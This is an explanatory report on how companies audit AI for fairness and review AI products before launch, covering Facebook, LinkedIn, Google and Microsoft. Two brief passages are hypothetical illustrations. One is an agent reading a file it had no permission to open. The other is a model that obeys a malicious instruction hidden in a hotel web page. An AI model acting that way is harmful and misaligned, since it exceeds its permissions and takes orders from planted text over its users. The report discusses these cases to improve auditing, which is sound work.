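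### Facebook's framework: separating the choice from the measurement

Yee and colleagues measured a model and also questioned whether Twitter should use it. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) assigns these tasks to different people at Facebook. Leaders ask whether a product's goals are fair at the product level and whether its rules are fair at the policy level. At the implementation level, engineers check whether models and human reviewers apply the rules as intended. The paper says product and policy staff should decide how to weigh people's competing interests, with advice from experts and people who might be harmed.

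Suppose a system removes bullying posts. It can make a false positive, by removing a harmless post, or a false negative, by leaving a bullying post up. Let *c* be the cost of a false negative divided by the cost of a false positive, and let *p* be the probability that a post is bullying. Removing the post has an expected cost of 1 − p, and leaving it up has an expected cost of cp. The two are equal when

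p = 1 / (1 + c)

Removing posts above that probability minimises the total harm from wrongful removals and missed posts. If the company thinks a wrongful removal is ten times as bad as a missed post, *c* is 0.1 and the threshold is about 91%.

Often nobody has chosen a value for *c*, so the engineers infer one from the model's cut-off. They estimate what share of the posts scoring close to the cut-off really break the rule. In an invented example, the share is 90% for posts by group A and 75% for posts by group B, so the system removes group B's posts on weaker evidence. The cut-off then implies that a wrongful removal is nine times as bad as a missed post for group A, but only three times as bad for group B. If the company did not intend this difference, the engineers have found a fault.

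Bakalar and colleagues prefer this to comparing each group's overall error rates, because easy cases can distort those rates. Suppose a system had to miss the same share of bullying from every group. Some users could post large amounts of obvious abuse, and the system would catch nearly all of it. To keep their group's miss rate equal to the others', it would then have to be more lenient towards the rest of the group's posts.

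The same idea applies to human reviewers, whose labels train the model. Reviewers don't give scores, so the researchers infer each reviewer's threshold from mistakes that an expert finds in a sample. They use signal detection theory, a model from psychology in which harmless and bullying posts produce two overlapping bell curves of evidence in the reviewer's mind. FPR is the share of harmless posts the reviewer wrongly flags, FNR is the share of bullying posts the reviewer misses, and φ is the proportion of all posts that are bullying. With Φ⁻¹ as the inverse of the standard bell curve's cumulative distribution, the steps are:

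t = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR)

d′ = t − Φ⁻¹(FNR)

c = ((1 − φ) / φ) × exp(−td′ + d′²/2)

The reviewer's cut-off is *t*, and *d′* is the distance between the two curves. If 10% of posts are bullying, and a reviewer wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts and misses 20% of bullying ones, *c* is about 3.3, meaning the reviewer acts as though a missed post were about 3.3 times as bad as a wrongful flag. The auditor can repeat the calculation for posts by another group and compare the results.

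Facebook disclosed no result from a live product, and the bullying system is an illustration. Bakalar and colleagues say they sometimes lacked the demographic data to study a group. The framework also leaves a lot of power with product leaders, because an engineer can show that a system departs from the company's chosen trade-off but doesn't decide whether that trade-off is acceptable.

Google researchers had also withheld details in a 2019 paper. *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* reports that they improved a production model's fairness measurements for two sensitive groups, partly by using a larger model. But Bakalar and colleagues note that it does not specify the exact setting, so outsiders cannot judge what the improvement meant to users.

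### LinkedIn's framework: a result on a real product

Joaquin Quiñonero-Candela helped write Facebook's framework and was later the first author of one at LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. The LinkedIn framework, described in *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023), is also meant to spare engineers from choosing between definitions of fairness. LinkedIn's AI should treat people equally by default, and product teams can then take separate steps to make outcomes more equal.

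For example, a recruiter's search might return 80 men and 20 women. If a fifth of the qualified people are women, the model could meet LinkedIn's standard, provided its scores were equally accurate for both sexes. The product team might still prompt the recruiter to consider a wider range of skills. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues acknowledge that equal treatment alone can preserve existing inequalities.

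When a model ranks people for scarce opportunities, LinkedIn measures predictive parity:

Y ⊥ A | Ŷ

LinkedIn checks that among people with the same score (Ŷ), the real outcome (Y) does not depend on their group (A). For people who only view the recommendations, it checks instead that each group gets a minimum quality of service.

The researchers tried this on People Also Viewed, which suggests profiles. Women's profiles led to more new connections than men's profiles with the same score, so the model was scoring women too low. The gap was 13.3%. LinkedIn's rules required the team to investigate the cause and try remedies that did not use gender before considering one that did. Adding many ordinary features to the model left the gap at 13.1%, and the best automatic selection of features reduced it only to 10.7%. Correcting the scores separately for men and women removed the gap in tests on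 stored data.

The team then compared the old and corrected models on real users. The correction reduced the gap and increased actions such as clicking on a profile by 2%. Showing more women's profiles might also have exposed women to more harassment, so the team measured how they responded to the extra contact:

| Women's responses | Old model | Corrected model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accepted a connection request | 20.3% | 23.4% |
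| Replied to a message | 31.3% | 30.6% |
| Reported an unwanted request | 0.0047% | 0.0046% |

These figures are approximate because the same woman could appear in both versions of the feature. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues say they made these checks before shipping the correction, but they give no results from after a full launch. This is still the clearest published case of one of these frameworks leading to a measured improvement. The decision was also easy for LinkedIn because the fairer model increased the product's main metric, so the case doesn't show what the company would have done if that model had reduced clicks by 2%.

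LinkedIn later extended its measurements to race and ethnicity, which only about 6% of its US members had disclosed. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates the probability of each racial category from a member's surname and location. The Responsible AI team holds these estimates and the product team holds the model's scores. Encryption lets the two teams combine their data without either seeing the other's individual records. The product team, whose model is under review, decrypts only the totals for each group and is the first to see the result.

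Osoba and colleagues report low bias in two live ranking systems. In one, they found no significant disadvantage to historically marginalised groups in the top six places. In the other, the uncertainty ranges for all six racial categories overlapped, which met LinkedIn's standard for low bias.

That standard is easier to meet when the data are poor, because noisy measurements have wide ranges that overlap more. Uncertain guesses about race also make real differences look smaller, as Osoba and colleagues acknowledge. In the second system, every group scored below 80% of the figure for the full test population. The researchers think this happened because they had to exclude members in some states. These results are reassuring for the people included, but they can't rule out moderate bias.

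### Auditing generative models and agents

Twitter's model took in a picture and returned a point, but a generative model can answer the same question in many ways. An agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a database, may take many steps before anyone sees a result. Audit research has been slow to adapt. Only 29.3% of the documents on integrated systems that Davis and colleagues reviewed covered general-purpose, generative or multimodal systems.

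Researchers at eBay, Microsoft Research and two universities propose using AI agents to help human auditors. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) divide the work into three phases. Suppose a marketplace wants to audit a chatbot that writes descriptions of second-hand goods. In the first phase, Investigate, an AI assistant suggests requests that might produce harmful text, and the auditor tries them and reads the replies. In Deliberate, another assistant points out possible failures, such as an insulting assumption about a buyer. The auditor considers whether these failures are real and works from a draft report. In Interpret, software combines reports from many sessions, and the company's staff decide which findings need attention.

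AI assistants could help a small team examine far more conversations. However, an auditor who sees the AI's list of failures may stop looking for others, and a summary may make a rare but serious report easy to miss. The company would need to check the assistants as well as the chatbot.

An agent may also reach the right result improperly, for example by booking the right flight after reading a file it had no permission to open. *Beyond Task Completion* (2025) therefore assesses whether agents follow instructions, obey policies and use their memory properly, as well as whether they finish the task. The framework, developed with feedback from large-scale deployments at the company MontyCloud, revealed agents that broke policies and missed important context. Past activity logs may not reveal such problems, because they may not represent the situations an agent will meet after release. *Adaptive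 Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing selected situations as well as reading the logs.

The hardest new problem for an auditor is that the system may change within a week. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) proposes a procedure for companies whose employees build their own agents. For example, if someone in finance builds an agent to answer questions about travel expenses, the company first makes a dependency map, which lists everything the agent needs, including its model, instructions, policy documents, database connection and permissions. The company then writes a readiness contract, a list of minimum conditions. The agent must be able to open the current policy, reach the database, answer in the right format and handle a few sample questions correctly.

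Software checks these conditions on a schedule and after any relevant change. If someone moves the policy document, the agent might keep answering from an old copy. The check should detect this, identify the type of failure, estimate its effect, and alert the person responsible for the agent before employees rely on wrong answers.

The procedure tests for operational failures and is not meant to prove that the agent always behaves correctly. An agent could pass every check and still reject more claims from one group of employees than another. To detect this, the company would have to add a fairness test to the contract.

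Other frameworks specify when people should review a system again. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recommends reassessing an agent's risk when it gains a new integration or access to more data. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) would link every model update to a documented reason, a new evaluation and an explicit approval, so that an investigator could later identify which version caused a problem.

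A company that uses another company's model has less control because the supplier may change it. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) advises such companies to use a fixed version where possible, record which model answered each request, and audit again when the supplier announces that it is withdrawing a version. It also advises them to keep the exact test instructions, because without these they can't tell whether a different result comes from the model or from the test.

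Brundage and colleagues want audit certificates to lapse when a system changes materially, but note that there is no consensus on what should trigger a new assessment. If every small update required one, auditors could never keep up. If the product team decided which updates mattered, it could avoid an audit by calling a change minor. Audits tied to a public launch can also miss developers' most advanced systems, which are often used internally. *Can AI be Auditable?* warns that in such cases enforcement depends on the company's goodwill.

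### What the audit tools leave out

Software for measuring a model is much easier to find than tools for the rest of an audit. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) catalogued 390 tools and interviewed 35 practitioners at 24 organisations, including large technology companies. They counted 184 tools for choosing or managing standards and 116 for analysing performance, but only 43 for discovering harms, 13 for supporting campaigns for change, and two for communicating the results. The paper's summary table gives slightly higher numbers for most categories, with the same pattern.

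Even the plentiful types of tools often disappointed the people who used them. Many standards were general statements or checklists, and only 8% of the tools in the standards category included code or data. Some practitioners found them too vague, while others said they concentrated on fairness and neglected issues such as privacy. One interviewee described a gap between lawyers and compliance staff on one side and engineers on the other. An employee of a large technology company wanted regulators to give technically feasible instructions that separate what companies must do from what they should or could do.

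Twitter used HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to report faults, to let the public look for harms in its cropping algorithm that its own staff might miss. Ojewale and colleagues found fewer tools for identifying and working with the people a system affects, who may not be able to write a technical report.

Auditors also use full audit frameworks much less often than individual tools. Ojewale and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 152 audit practitioners, in which 62% used existing tools but only 7% followed a standardised framework for the whole audit. A company may therefore have good software for comparing error rates but no agreed procedure for deciding what to test or who must respond to the results.

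Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025 for *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*. They found that companies had adopted more toolkits and guidelines, and that responsible-AI work had become more routine. But staff still lacked training and organisational support, and the tools often did not fit their products or ways of working. Five of the review's nine authors worked at Microsoft Research, so this is partly the industry's own assessment.

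The studies have a similar weakness. Researchers conducted interviews in 106 of them but controlled experiments in only two, so there is plenty of evidence about what employees think of these tools and very little about whether using them improves products.

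## How does Google review AI before launch?

In December 2018, six months after publishing its AI Principles, Google announced a formal structure for reviewing new projects, products and business deals against them. It has since moved the reviewers several times, rewritten the principles, and set up separate approval processes for AI models and the products built on them.

The original principles, which appear in full in Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023), had two parts. The first set out seven objectives for employees, including avoiding unfair bias, testing for safety and protecting privacy. The second listed four kinds of AI that Google would not design or deploy: technology likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and technology whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. Google allowed exceptions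 to the ban on harmful technology where the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. It kept the principles general so that they would suit new technology, which meant reviewers had to interpret them in each case.

### The three groups announced in 2018

A responsible innovation team made the first assessments and ran the process day to day. Its members, some part-time, included user researchers, social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists, policy and privacy advisers and lawyers. Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, advised on the technology and its uses. A council of senior executives handled the hardest cases and those that affected several products.

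According to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update*, the central team began with about half a dozen full-time employees. By 2021, hundreds of people across dozens of teams took part in some way. Google described a three-tier structure. The first tier was privacy, safety and user-experience specialists within the product teams. The second was the central team and several specialised committees, and the top tier was the executive council, by then called the Advanced Technology Review Council. Senior product, research and business executives served on the council in rotation. They had enough authority to enforce its decisions, but product and business executives also have an interest in launching their own products.

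Google also formed an external advisory group in 2019 but dissolved it about ten days later, according to TechRadar's *Google dissolves AI ethics council*. Reviewers could still consult outsiders on particular cases, but only employees and executives had a regular role in reviews.

### One proposal, from intake to adjustment

Google's one-page summary, *The AI Principles Review Process*, divides a review into intake, analysis, decision and adjustment, and notes that each review is different. Suppose a gym chain asks Google for software that recognises members' faces at the door.

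At intake, the team that wants to build the software asks for advice. Any team can do this, and reviewers also look through new research papers and product ideas. The reviewers then identify the principles that matter most, which for the gym would probably be privacy, unfair bias and the ban on some kinds of surveillance.

During analysis, the reviewers consider how large the benefits and harms could be and how many people they would affect. For example, gym entry software could let members in without a card, but it might turn away darker-skinned members more often, and the gym could tell an employer how often someone visits. The reviewers consult colleagues who specialise in privacy, security and fairness. They can also ask Google's employee resource groups for cultural context, according to Google's *AI Governance reviews and operations*, an undated public description of the process.

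Reviewers also look at earlier decisions. In 2018 the executive council agreed that Google Cloud should not yet sell general-purpose facial recognition, and advised the team to concentrate on narrow uses. Google later approved a tightly restricted tool that recognises celebrities. Reviewers of the gym software would have to decide which case it resembles more. Comparing consenting members with the gym's own list is a fairly narrow use, but the software would be general-purpose if any customer could point it at a crowd.

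The reviewers then decide whether Google should pursue the application. If the answer might affect several products, the executive council decides instead. Either group's decision can become a precedent. If Google accepts the gym's proposal, a hotel chain that asks for something similar next year may get a quicker answer.

In the adjustment step, reviewers recommend technical tests and ways to reduce the risks, and may consult outside advisers such as human rights experts. They might ask the gym team to measure errors by skin tone, delete images of passers-by and keep a card reader for anyone who prefers one. Google places this step after the decision, so an approval may depend on work the product team hasn't done yet. The summary doesn't include a step for checking that the team did this work.

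Precedents make decisions more consistent and save reviewers from restarting the argument about surveillance every time, but they can become outdated as the technology improves. Google Cloud dealt with this in one case by reconsidering its 2019 decision against a credit-scoring product. It confirmed the decision in 2020 and later paused all custom work on creditworthiness. The comparison with case law is limited because outsiders know only the precedents Google has chosen to describe, and the highest body in the process consisted of Google executives. Courts generally publish their reasons, and the losing side can often appeal to judges who have no stake in the outcome.

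### Separate committees for Cloud, health and privacy

Google Cloud sells AI to other organisations, so its reviewers need to consider how customers might use it as well as how Google would. By 2021, Google Cloud had two committees of its own.

The product committee reviewed what Cloud's AI and industry teams planned to sell. It assessed the opportunities and harms under each principle, discussed them in a live meeting and produced a plan of changes to align the product with the principles. The deal committee reviewed custom projects for particular customers before Google had built anything. The gym's request would have gone to this committee if no existing product could meet it.

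Four senior executives from different parts of the business sat on the deal committee, and all four had to agree. One doubtful member could block an approval at that level, but the committee could also escalate a case, so that member might only have moved the decision to more senior people. Google did not say how often this happened or how those cases ended.

Google had an ethics committee for health products from 2020, with members from bioethics, clinical medicine, law, research and business. Employees could first take a question to an informal discussion called the Health Ethics Cafe, and the most difficult cases went to the committee. A Privacy Advisory Council reviewed every project for privacy concerns, whether or not it used AI.

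Specialised committees understand their own products better than a central team could, but they may interpret the same principle differently. A company with many committees also needs clear rules about which committee a project has to satisfy.

### How reviewers weigh the risks

In 2022 the central team adopted a new framework for assessing risk. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) defines risk as the magnitude of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency. This resembles the FMEA calculation but omits the score for how hard a failure is to detect. Reviewers start with inherent risk, the risk before any safeguards, and match each risk to measures that might reduce it.

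Reviewers also consider the harm of not launching. A tool that helps doctors diagnose a disease might raise privacy concerns, but launching it late could delay patients' diagnoses. In 2023, Google weighed the danger of deepfakes against the benefit to small businesses of generating realistic pictures of people, and released the technology with strict testing and filters. Comparing these harms is reasonable, but it also gives every product team an argument for release, because delaying nearly any useful product does some harm.

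The ban on some kinds of surveillance needed more interpretation because countries disagree about what surveillance is. Google piloted three-step guidelines in 2022. Reviewers consider how customers will use the technology, then whether the user is a government, a company or an individual, and finally the likely effects and possible safeguards. The company used the guidelines to review Dynamic World, a dataset that tracks land use from satellite images. For the gym, reviewers might ask whether the contract should forbid using the software anywhere but the entrance.

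A central team called ProFair tested products for unfair bias. It had help from 423 volunteers in Google's offices around the world, who could spend up to a fifth of their working time on such projects if their managers approved. The volunteers could notice problems that a team in California might miss, but a manager with a deadline could refuse to give them the time.

According to Google, reviewers might approve a product, approve it with recommendations, or advise a more thorough reworking. These examples do not include refusal, although the one-page summary allows reviewers to decide against an application altogether.

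The rules about which projects needed a review also changed. In 2021 the executive council decided that no large language model should launch without a full review against the principles. In 2022 the teams behind Search, YouTube, Ads and the Assistant requested reviews, mainly through an internal website. By 2023 Google said it reviewed all generative AI projects, paying particular attention to areas such as health, finance, employment, government and surveillance. A team accused of bypassing review has therefore broken a rule only if the review was required, as it is for generative products, rather than voluntary.

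### What the review counts leave out

Google has disclosed few figures for its reviews, and all of them are rounded.

| Period | Reviews | What Google disclosed about them |
|---|---:|---|
| June to December 2018 | More than 100 | Most projects fitted the principles; Google modified some and held back a small number |
| 2022 | "Hundreds" | Most products could launch if their teams applied the reviewers' suggestions |
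| 2023 | More than 500 | Most concerned putting generative AI into products and features |

The 2023 total was more than double the 2022 total, so if it was close to 500, there were about 250 reviews or fewer in 2022. These totals count reviews rather than products, and one product can have many reviews. LaMDA, a conversational language model that Google let outsiders try in 2022, had gone through eleven by the end of that year.

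The figures for 2022 and 2023 don't show how many proposals the reviewers refused or delayed, how long reviews took, or how often teams ignored suggestions. They also omit the total number of AI launches, so a reader can't calculate what share of products were reviewed. If the number of reviews doubled but the number of reviewers stayed the same, each review could have become shorter.

Even a count of refusals would be hard to interpret. Reviewers may refuse few projects because teams abandon ideas they expect to be rejected, in which case the process could still have a large effect. Reviewers may also seldom refuse because they expect executives to overrule them. To separate these explanations, an outsider would need examples of what teams first proposed and what they released.

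Google's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that the company's Content Adversarial Red Team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025. These exercises could supply good evidence for a launch review, but the number does not show what reviewers did with that evidence.

### Where Google put its reviewers, 2021–2024

In February 2021, after the dispute over Timnit Gebru's departure, Google brought its responsible-AI teams together under one executive, Marian Croak. This first large reorganisation affected researchers more than reviewers. *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) described it as an attempt to stabilise the groups. The combined organisation was growing to about 200 experts by the end of the year. It advised product teams and built tools for them, while the central Responsible Innovation team continued to run the reviews.

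In 2022 Google moved the Responsible Innovation team into its company-wide Office of Compliance and Integrity. Google called the move a milestone that reflected its maturing governance. A compliance office was in some ways a sensible place for reviewers, since it does not launch products.

Google began merging its AI reviews with its general system for managing business risks in 2023. It wrote that this system would support "first-line reviews of AI-related issues". In the three lines model, the people building a new product are the first line. Moving work to them helps a company handle hundreds of reviews, but it also gives the product team more influence over what specialists see.

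The central team broke up soon afterwards. According to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*, the team's founder and leader, Jen Gennai, left suddenly in early 2024. About 90% of its members moved to Trust and Safety, a group within the global affairs division. Some employees questioned whether Google could still keep its promise to develop AI responsibly.

In April 2024, Google said in *Building for our AI future* that it had moved responsibility teams into Trust and Safety, where it was investing more in testing, and that the changes would make responsibility and accountability clearer. It also announced that the responsible-AI teams in its research division would join Google DeepMind, which develops its Gemini models, to be closer to where the models are built.

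The reviews continued after these changes, but the people who had interpreted the principles full time now worked in a group with many other duties. The split also separated them from the researchers, who went to DeepMind. A large testing group may still find more faults than a small ethics team.

### The 2025 rewriting of the AI Principles

In February 2025 Google replaced the seven objectives and four exclusions with a shorter statement about bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration. The new version drops the list of applications that Google will not pursue, including the explicit promises about weapons and surveillance. It still refers to international law and human rights. Google later wrote that it had updated the principles to reflect its latest understanding of AI's opportunities and risks.

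The change affects reviewers even if they ask most of the same questions. Under the old text, a reviewer who found that a project's main purpose was to injure people could reject it without discussing its benefits. The reviewer now has to argue that the project is irresponsible or conflicts with human rights, and a colleague can respond by arguing for its value. The old exclusions were not perfectly clear either, as the surveillance guidelines showed, but they put the burden of argument on the people who wanted to go ahead.

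Google's leaders may see the change as smaller than its critics do. Alex Turner, a former DeepMind researcher who opposed the company's Pentagon contract, writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that the laboratory's co-founder, Demis Hassabis, insisted the principles "haven't changed". The wording of the principles did change, so any continuity would have to be in how the company applies them.

### The structure in February 2026

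By February 2026 Google had separate approval routes for models and for applications. DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves the release of models such as Gemini. The 2024 technical report on Imagen 3 described DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council as having this role, and it is unclear whether the forum replaced the council or works alongside it.

Google reviews many more applications than models. It tracks the applications through its launch software, sends them to central experts for risk reviews, and has further review forums for particular kinds of application. For a travel assistant built on Gemini, DeepMind would first have to approve the model, and other reviewers would later consider the risks of letting the assistant read someone's email and pay for a hotel.

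This division of work avoids repeating every model test for every product, but each group may assume the other has dealt with a problem. For example, a model might resist malicious instructions in DeepMind's tests but, in a product, follow one hidden in a hotel's web page because the testers had not given it the product's tools. Google says it tests both models and products, and that it has formed a Novel AI Testing team for systems such as advanced agents.

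For the most severe dangers, reviewers use Google's Frontier Safety Framework, which is more specific than the AI Principles. It sets Critical Capability Levels, thresholds at which a model could pose severe risks without safeguards. These cover risks such as cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google recently added a level for harmful manipulation, the ability to systematically change people's beliefs or behaviour in conversation. When Google launched Gemini 3, it published a report on how the model compared with these thresholds and why the company considered it safe to release. Outside testers, including Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, also examined the model.

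The third body, the AGI Futures Council, consists of senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. The council makes recommendations to management and the board about long-term benefits, safety, security and international standards. It could alert the board to a worrying trend, but Google does not describe it as approving particular launches.

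### The August 2026 move to global affairs

On 5 August 2026, Google changed DeepMind's leadership. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) told staff that Hassabis would give up daily management and become its chair. Koray Kavukcuoglu would run the laboratory and report to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Pichai wrote that the company had to "continue to move fast and with clear purpose". Days later, Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) described a laboratory under considerable strain.

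Later that month Google decided to move DeepMind's AI responsibility team of about 90 people to its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. Google planned to complete the move in early September. The team tests models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users. Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal broke the story after seeing an internal email, according to *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs* (Drecksler, 2026).

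Some members of the team objected. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, citing the Journal, says they feared the move would make their research less independent and limit what they could learn about the Gemini developers' work. Without that knowledge, they might not know which questions to investigate. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) adds that the concerns included the team's ability to identify cybersecurity threats in new models.

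Google responded that many of its teams work on safety, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their influence on models and products. Helen King, the DeepMind vice-president who leads the team, said that it would keep its area of work, staff numbers, computing resources and access to DeepMind (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, on the Russian technology site iXBT). King also said that publishing research outside the company would remain important.

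Google's explanation is plausible if Trust and Safety is still in global affairs, as it was in 2024, because the move would then put the two groups in one division. The explanation is harder to reconcile with Google's reason for moving researchers into DeepMind that year. That move was meant to bring them closer to the models, while the August decision moves a team with similar concerns away from the models.

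The move could make the testers more or less independent. Testers outside DeepMind no longer depend for promotion on the people who need the model to ship, and many companies separate risk staff from product staff for that reason. But a finding that Gemini harms some users' mental health could be inconvenient for colleagues in global affairs who are trying to persuade legislators that Google's products are safe. Moving the team to a division that neither builds models nor lobbies would have avoided both conflicts.

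The reports describe a team that tests and studies models but does not approve their release. They do not suggest that the Launch Review forum has left DeepMind. The most direct risk is therefore that the forum receives weaker or later evidence. The team could reduce that risk if it keeps the access King promised.

### The current process under the five questions

Reviewers apply different standards to different risks. They can compare test results with a defined threshold when a model might help someone make a biological weapon. When the risk is unfair treatment or emotional dependence on a chatbot, they rely on content policies and Google's rewritten principles, which leave much more room for disagreement.

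DeepMind's reviewers can probably see more of a model than anyone outside the laboratory. People reviewing applications rely on the information they get from the launch system and the product team, and on the results of their own tests. The responsibility team's access now depends on an assurance from management, which is less reliable than financial auditors' formal right of access.

The reporting lines lead to the executives responsible for launches. Kavukcuoglu oversees Gemini's development, the Gemini app and the laboratory that contains the Launch Review forum. If the forum's members report to him, they are not independent of the launch. Some members of Alphabet's board sit on the AGI Futures Council, but that does not mean reviewers report to the board about individual products.

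On paper, the forum can stop a model's release, because the release needs its approval. For applications, Google says expert reviewers confirm that launches meet its standards, but it does not explain who decides when a reviewer objects and the product team disagrees. The AGI Futures Council can only make recommendations.

Google publishes more about its models than about most of its products. It releases model cards and, for its most advanced models, Frontier Safety Framework reports. Readers can learn from these documents which tests the company ran and why it considered the model safe, but usually not whether a reviewer disagreed, asked for more time or recommended a restriction that management rejected. Google's internal risk system may contain that information, which employees could use in later reviews.

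## How does Microsoft review AI before launch?

Microsoft's product teams assess and test their own AI under internal rules called the Responsible AI Standard, and experts from outside the team review the results before release. Products that could seriously affect someone's life also go through a Sensitive Use review.

Nearly everything the public knows about this process comes from Microsoft, mainly from the annual reports it has published since 2024. The latest, the *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), appeared in September, and its review figures cover July 2025 to June 2026.

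### The people who run the reviews

Microsoft adopted six principles for AI in 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. The Office of Responsible AI, led by chief responsible AI officer Natasha Crampton, turns these principles into rules. It also advises teams on the law, defines who is responsible for what, and runs Sensitive Use reviews.

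Senior executives oversee the programme through the Responsible AI Council, which meets every quarter. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer and executive vice-president of AI, lead the council. Its members are corporate vice-presidents from engineering, sales and other parts of the company. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, each is accountable for whether their group follows the rules. An engineering vice-president may therefore be responsible both for launching a product and for making sure it gets a proper review.

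Each vice-president has a division lead, who puts new policies into practice. Product groups also have responsible-AI champions, who help their colleagues meet the Standard and prepare for review. A champion knows the product well, but may find it awkward to object to a close colleague's work. Microsoft's responsible-AI community had more than 400 members at the end of 2023, according to the company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024).

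The programme's leaders regularly brief the board's Environmental, Social and Public Policy Committee. The committee can offer guidance, but Microsoft does not describe it as approving or rejecting products.

The role of Aether, Microsoft's expert committee on AI ethics, seems to have shrunk. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, an undated training page, describes an older procedure in which champions took the hardest cases to an Aether working group, and Aether advised the company's senior leaders. By 2024, a Sensitive Uses Panel, which included specialists in human rights, social science, privacy and security, was advising on the hardest cases. The 2025 report mentions Aether only as one of several teams that help identify, measure and manage risks, and the 2026 report's account of governance does not mention it. Microsoft does not explain the change in these reports,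 so Aether's experts may still be advising under another name.

### What the public Standard required

Microsoft wrote the first version of the Standard in 2019 for internal use. It published the second in June 2022 (Microsoft, 2022), so outsiders can see what the company asked of its teams.

The first requirement is an impact assessment, which a team completes on a standard template early in development, typically while still deciding what the product is for. The team describes the intended uses and how the system will solve the problem. It also lists the people who will oversee the system, the people it may affect, the data it needs, and any demographic groups that might get worse service. Reviewers must approve the assessment before development starts. The team must update it at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage.

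Because the team writes the assessment early, a later auditor should have a record of the system's intended uses, which many AI projects lack. However, each part of the company chooses reviewers through its own compliance process, so the reviewers may not be independent of the product's managers.

The assessment also helps the team find out whether special rules apply. In its submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a voluntary scheme for describing how organisations manage AI, Microsoft distinguishes restricted, sensitive and unsupported uses. The Office of Responsible AI sets specific limits on restricted uses. Teams must notify the office about sensitive uses, which then need additional governance. Unsupported uses are those that people might foreseeably try but that the team did not design or test the system for.

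The Standard also requires teams to write down what would count as good enough, which SMACTR does not. For the photo feature that groups 97% of lighter faces correctly and 93% of darker ones, the fairness rules would require the team to set a maximum difference between groups. The team could also set a minimum level of performance for everyone. If the team had chosen a maximum difference of three percentage points, the feature would fail.

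But failing would not necessarily stop the release. The team would have to reconsider the design and try to reduce the gap. It would then tell customers about any remaining difference and record any "justifiable factors" behind it, such as low image resolution. For some other goals, including human oversight, a team that misses its release criteria must consult the reviewers and write a plan for managing the shortfall until the team can close it. In a Sensitive Use case, the team also consults the Office of Responsible AI. Neither rule requires the team to delay the release until it fixes the problem.

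The Standard has a stricter rule for when the evidence doesn't support an intended use. The team must either stop advertising that use and warn existing customers, fix the problem, or discontinue the system.

Microsoft sets no general pass mark, so much depends on the limits each team chooses. A team that expected a four-point gap could set its limit at five. Reviewers would then have to notice that the limit was too generous and persuade the team to change it.

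### The re-engineered Standard

Microsoft added requirements for generative AI in 2023, followed by guidance on systems that remember their users, operate a computer or act on their own. It then rebuilt the whole Standard in 2025–2026. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams took part, and the company checked the result against more than 100 enacted and proposed laws.

The new Standard has two chapters. The Developer Chapter covers AI that Microsoft builds, including custom systems for particular customers. The Deployer Chapter, which had no equivalent in earlier versions, covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft gives to its employees or offers through its own websites and products. Under the Deployer Chapter, if the human resources department bought a chatbot from a start-up, it would have to assess the chatbot, record the risks that remained after any safeguards, and explain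 why it was going ahead.

The Developer Chapter contains core requirements, which apply to every product of a given type, and scenario requirements, which apply only in particular circumstances. Models, platforms on which customers build their own AI, and applications each have their own core requirements. For example, a writing assistant would have to meet the core requirements for applications. If Microsoft later let it send emails by itself, the requirements for agents would apply too. If it also held open-ended conversations and remembered them, it would come under a new Sensitive Interactions Policy, which limits humanlike behaviour and requires stronger safeguards for young people.

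This structure should make the rules easier to update, because Microsoft can change the requirements for agents without rewriting the requirements for other products. But it is harder for outsiders to evaluate, because the 2026 report describes how the new Standard is organised without reproducing the individual requirements. Readers can't tell, for example, whether a team that misses its release criteria may still launch if it has a plan to fix the problem later.

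### One product, from first questions to release

Suppose a Microsoft team wants to release a tool that reads job applications and suggests which candidates a recruiter should call first. The team first answers a few factual questions, and software uses the answers to assign the relevant requirements. The 2026 report doesn't list the questions, but they might include whether the tool generates text, informs decisions about people, or can contact a candidate without permission.

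Starting with factual questions is sensible because an engineer may not know whether a recruiting tool is "high-risk" under company policy, but will know that it reads job applications. A careless or optimistic answer, though, could lead to a less rigorous review. Microsoft says it has added quality controls to catch such errors, but does not report how often they find one.

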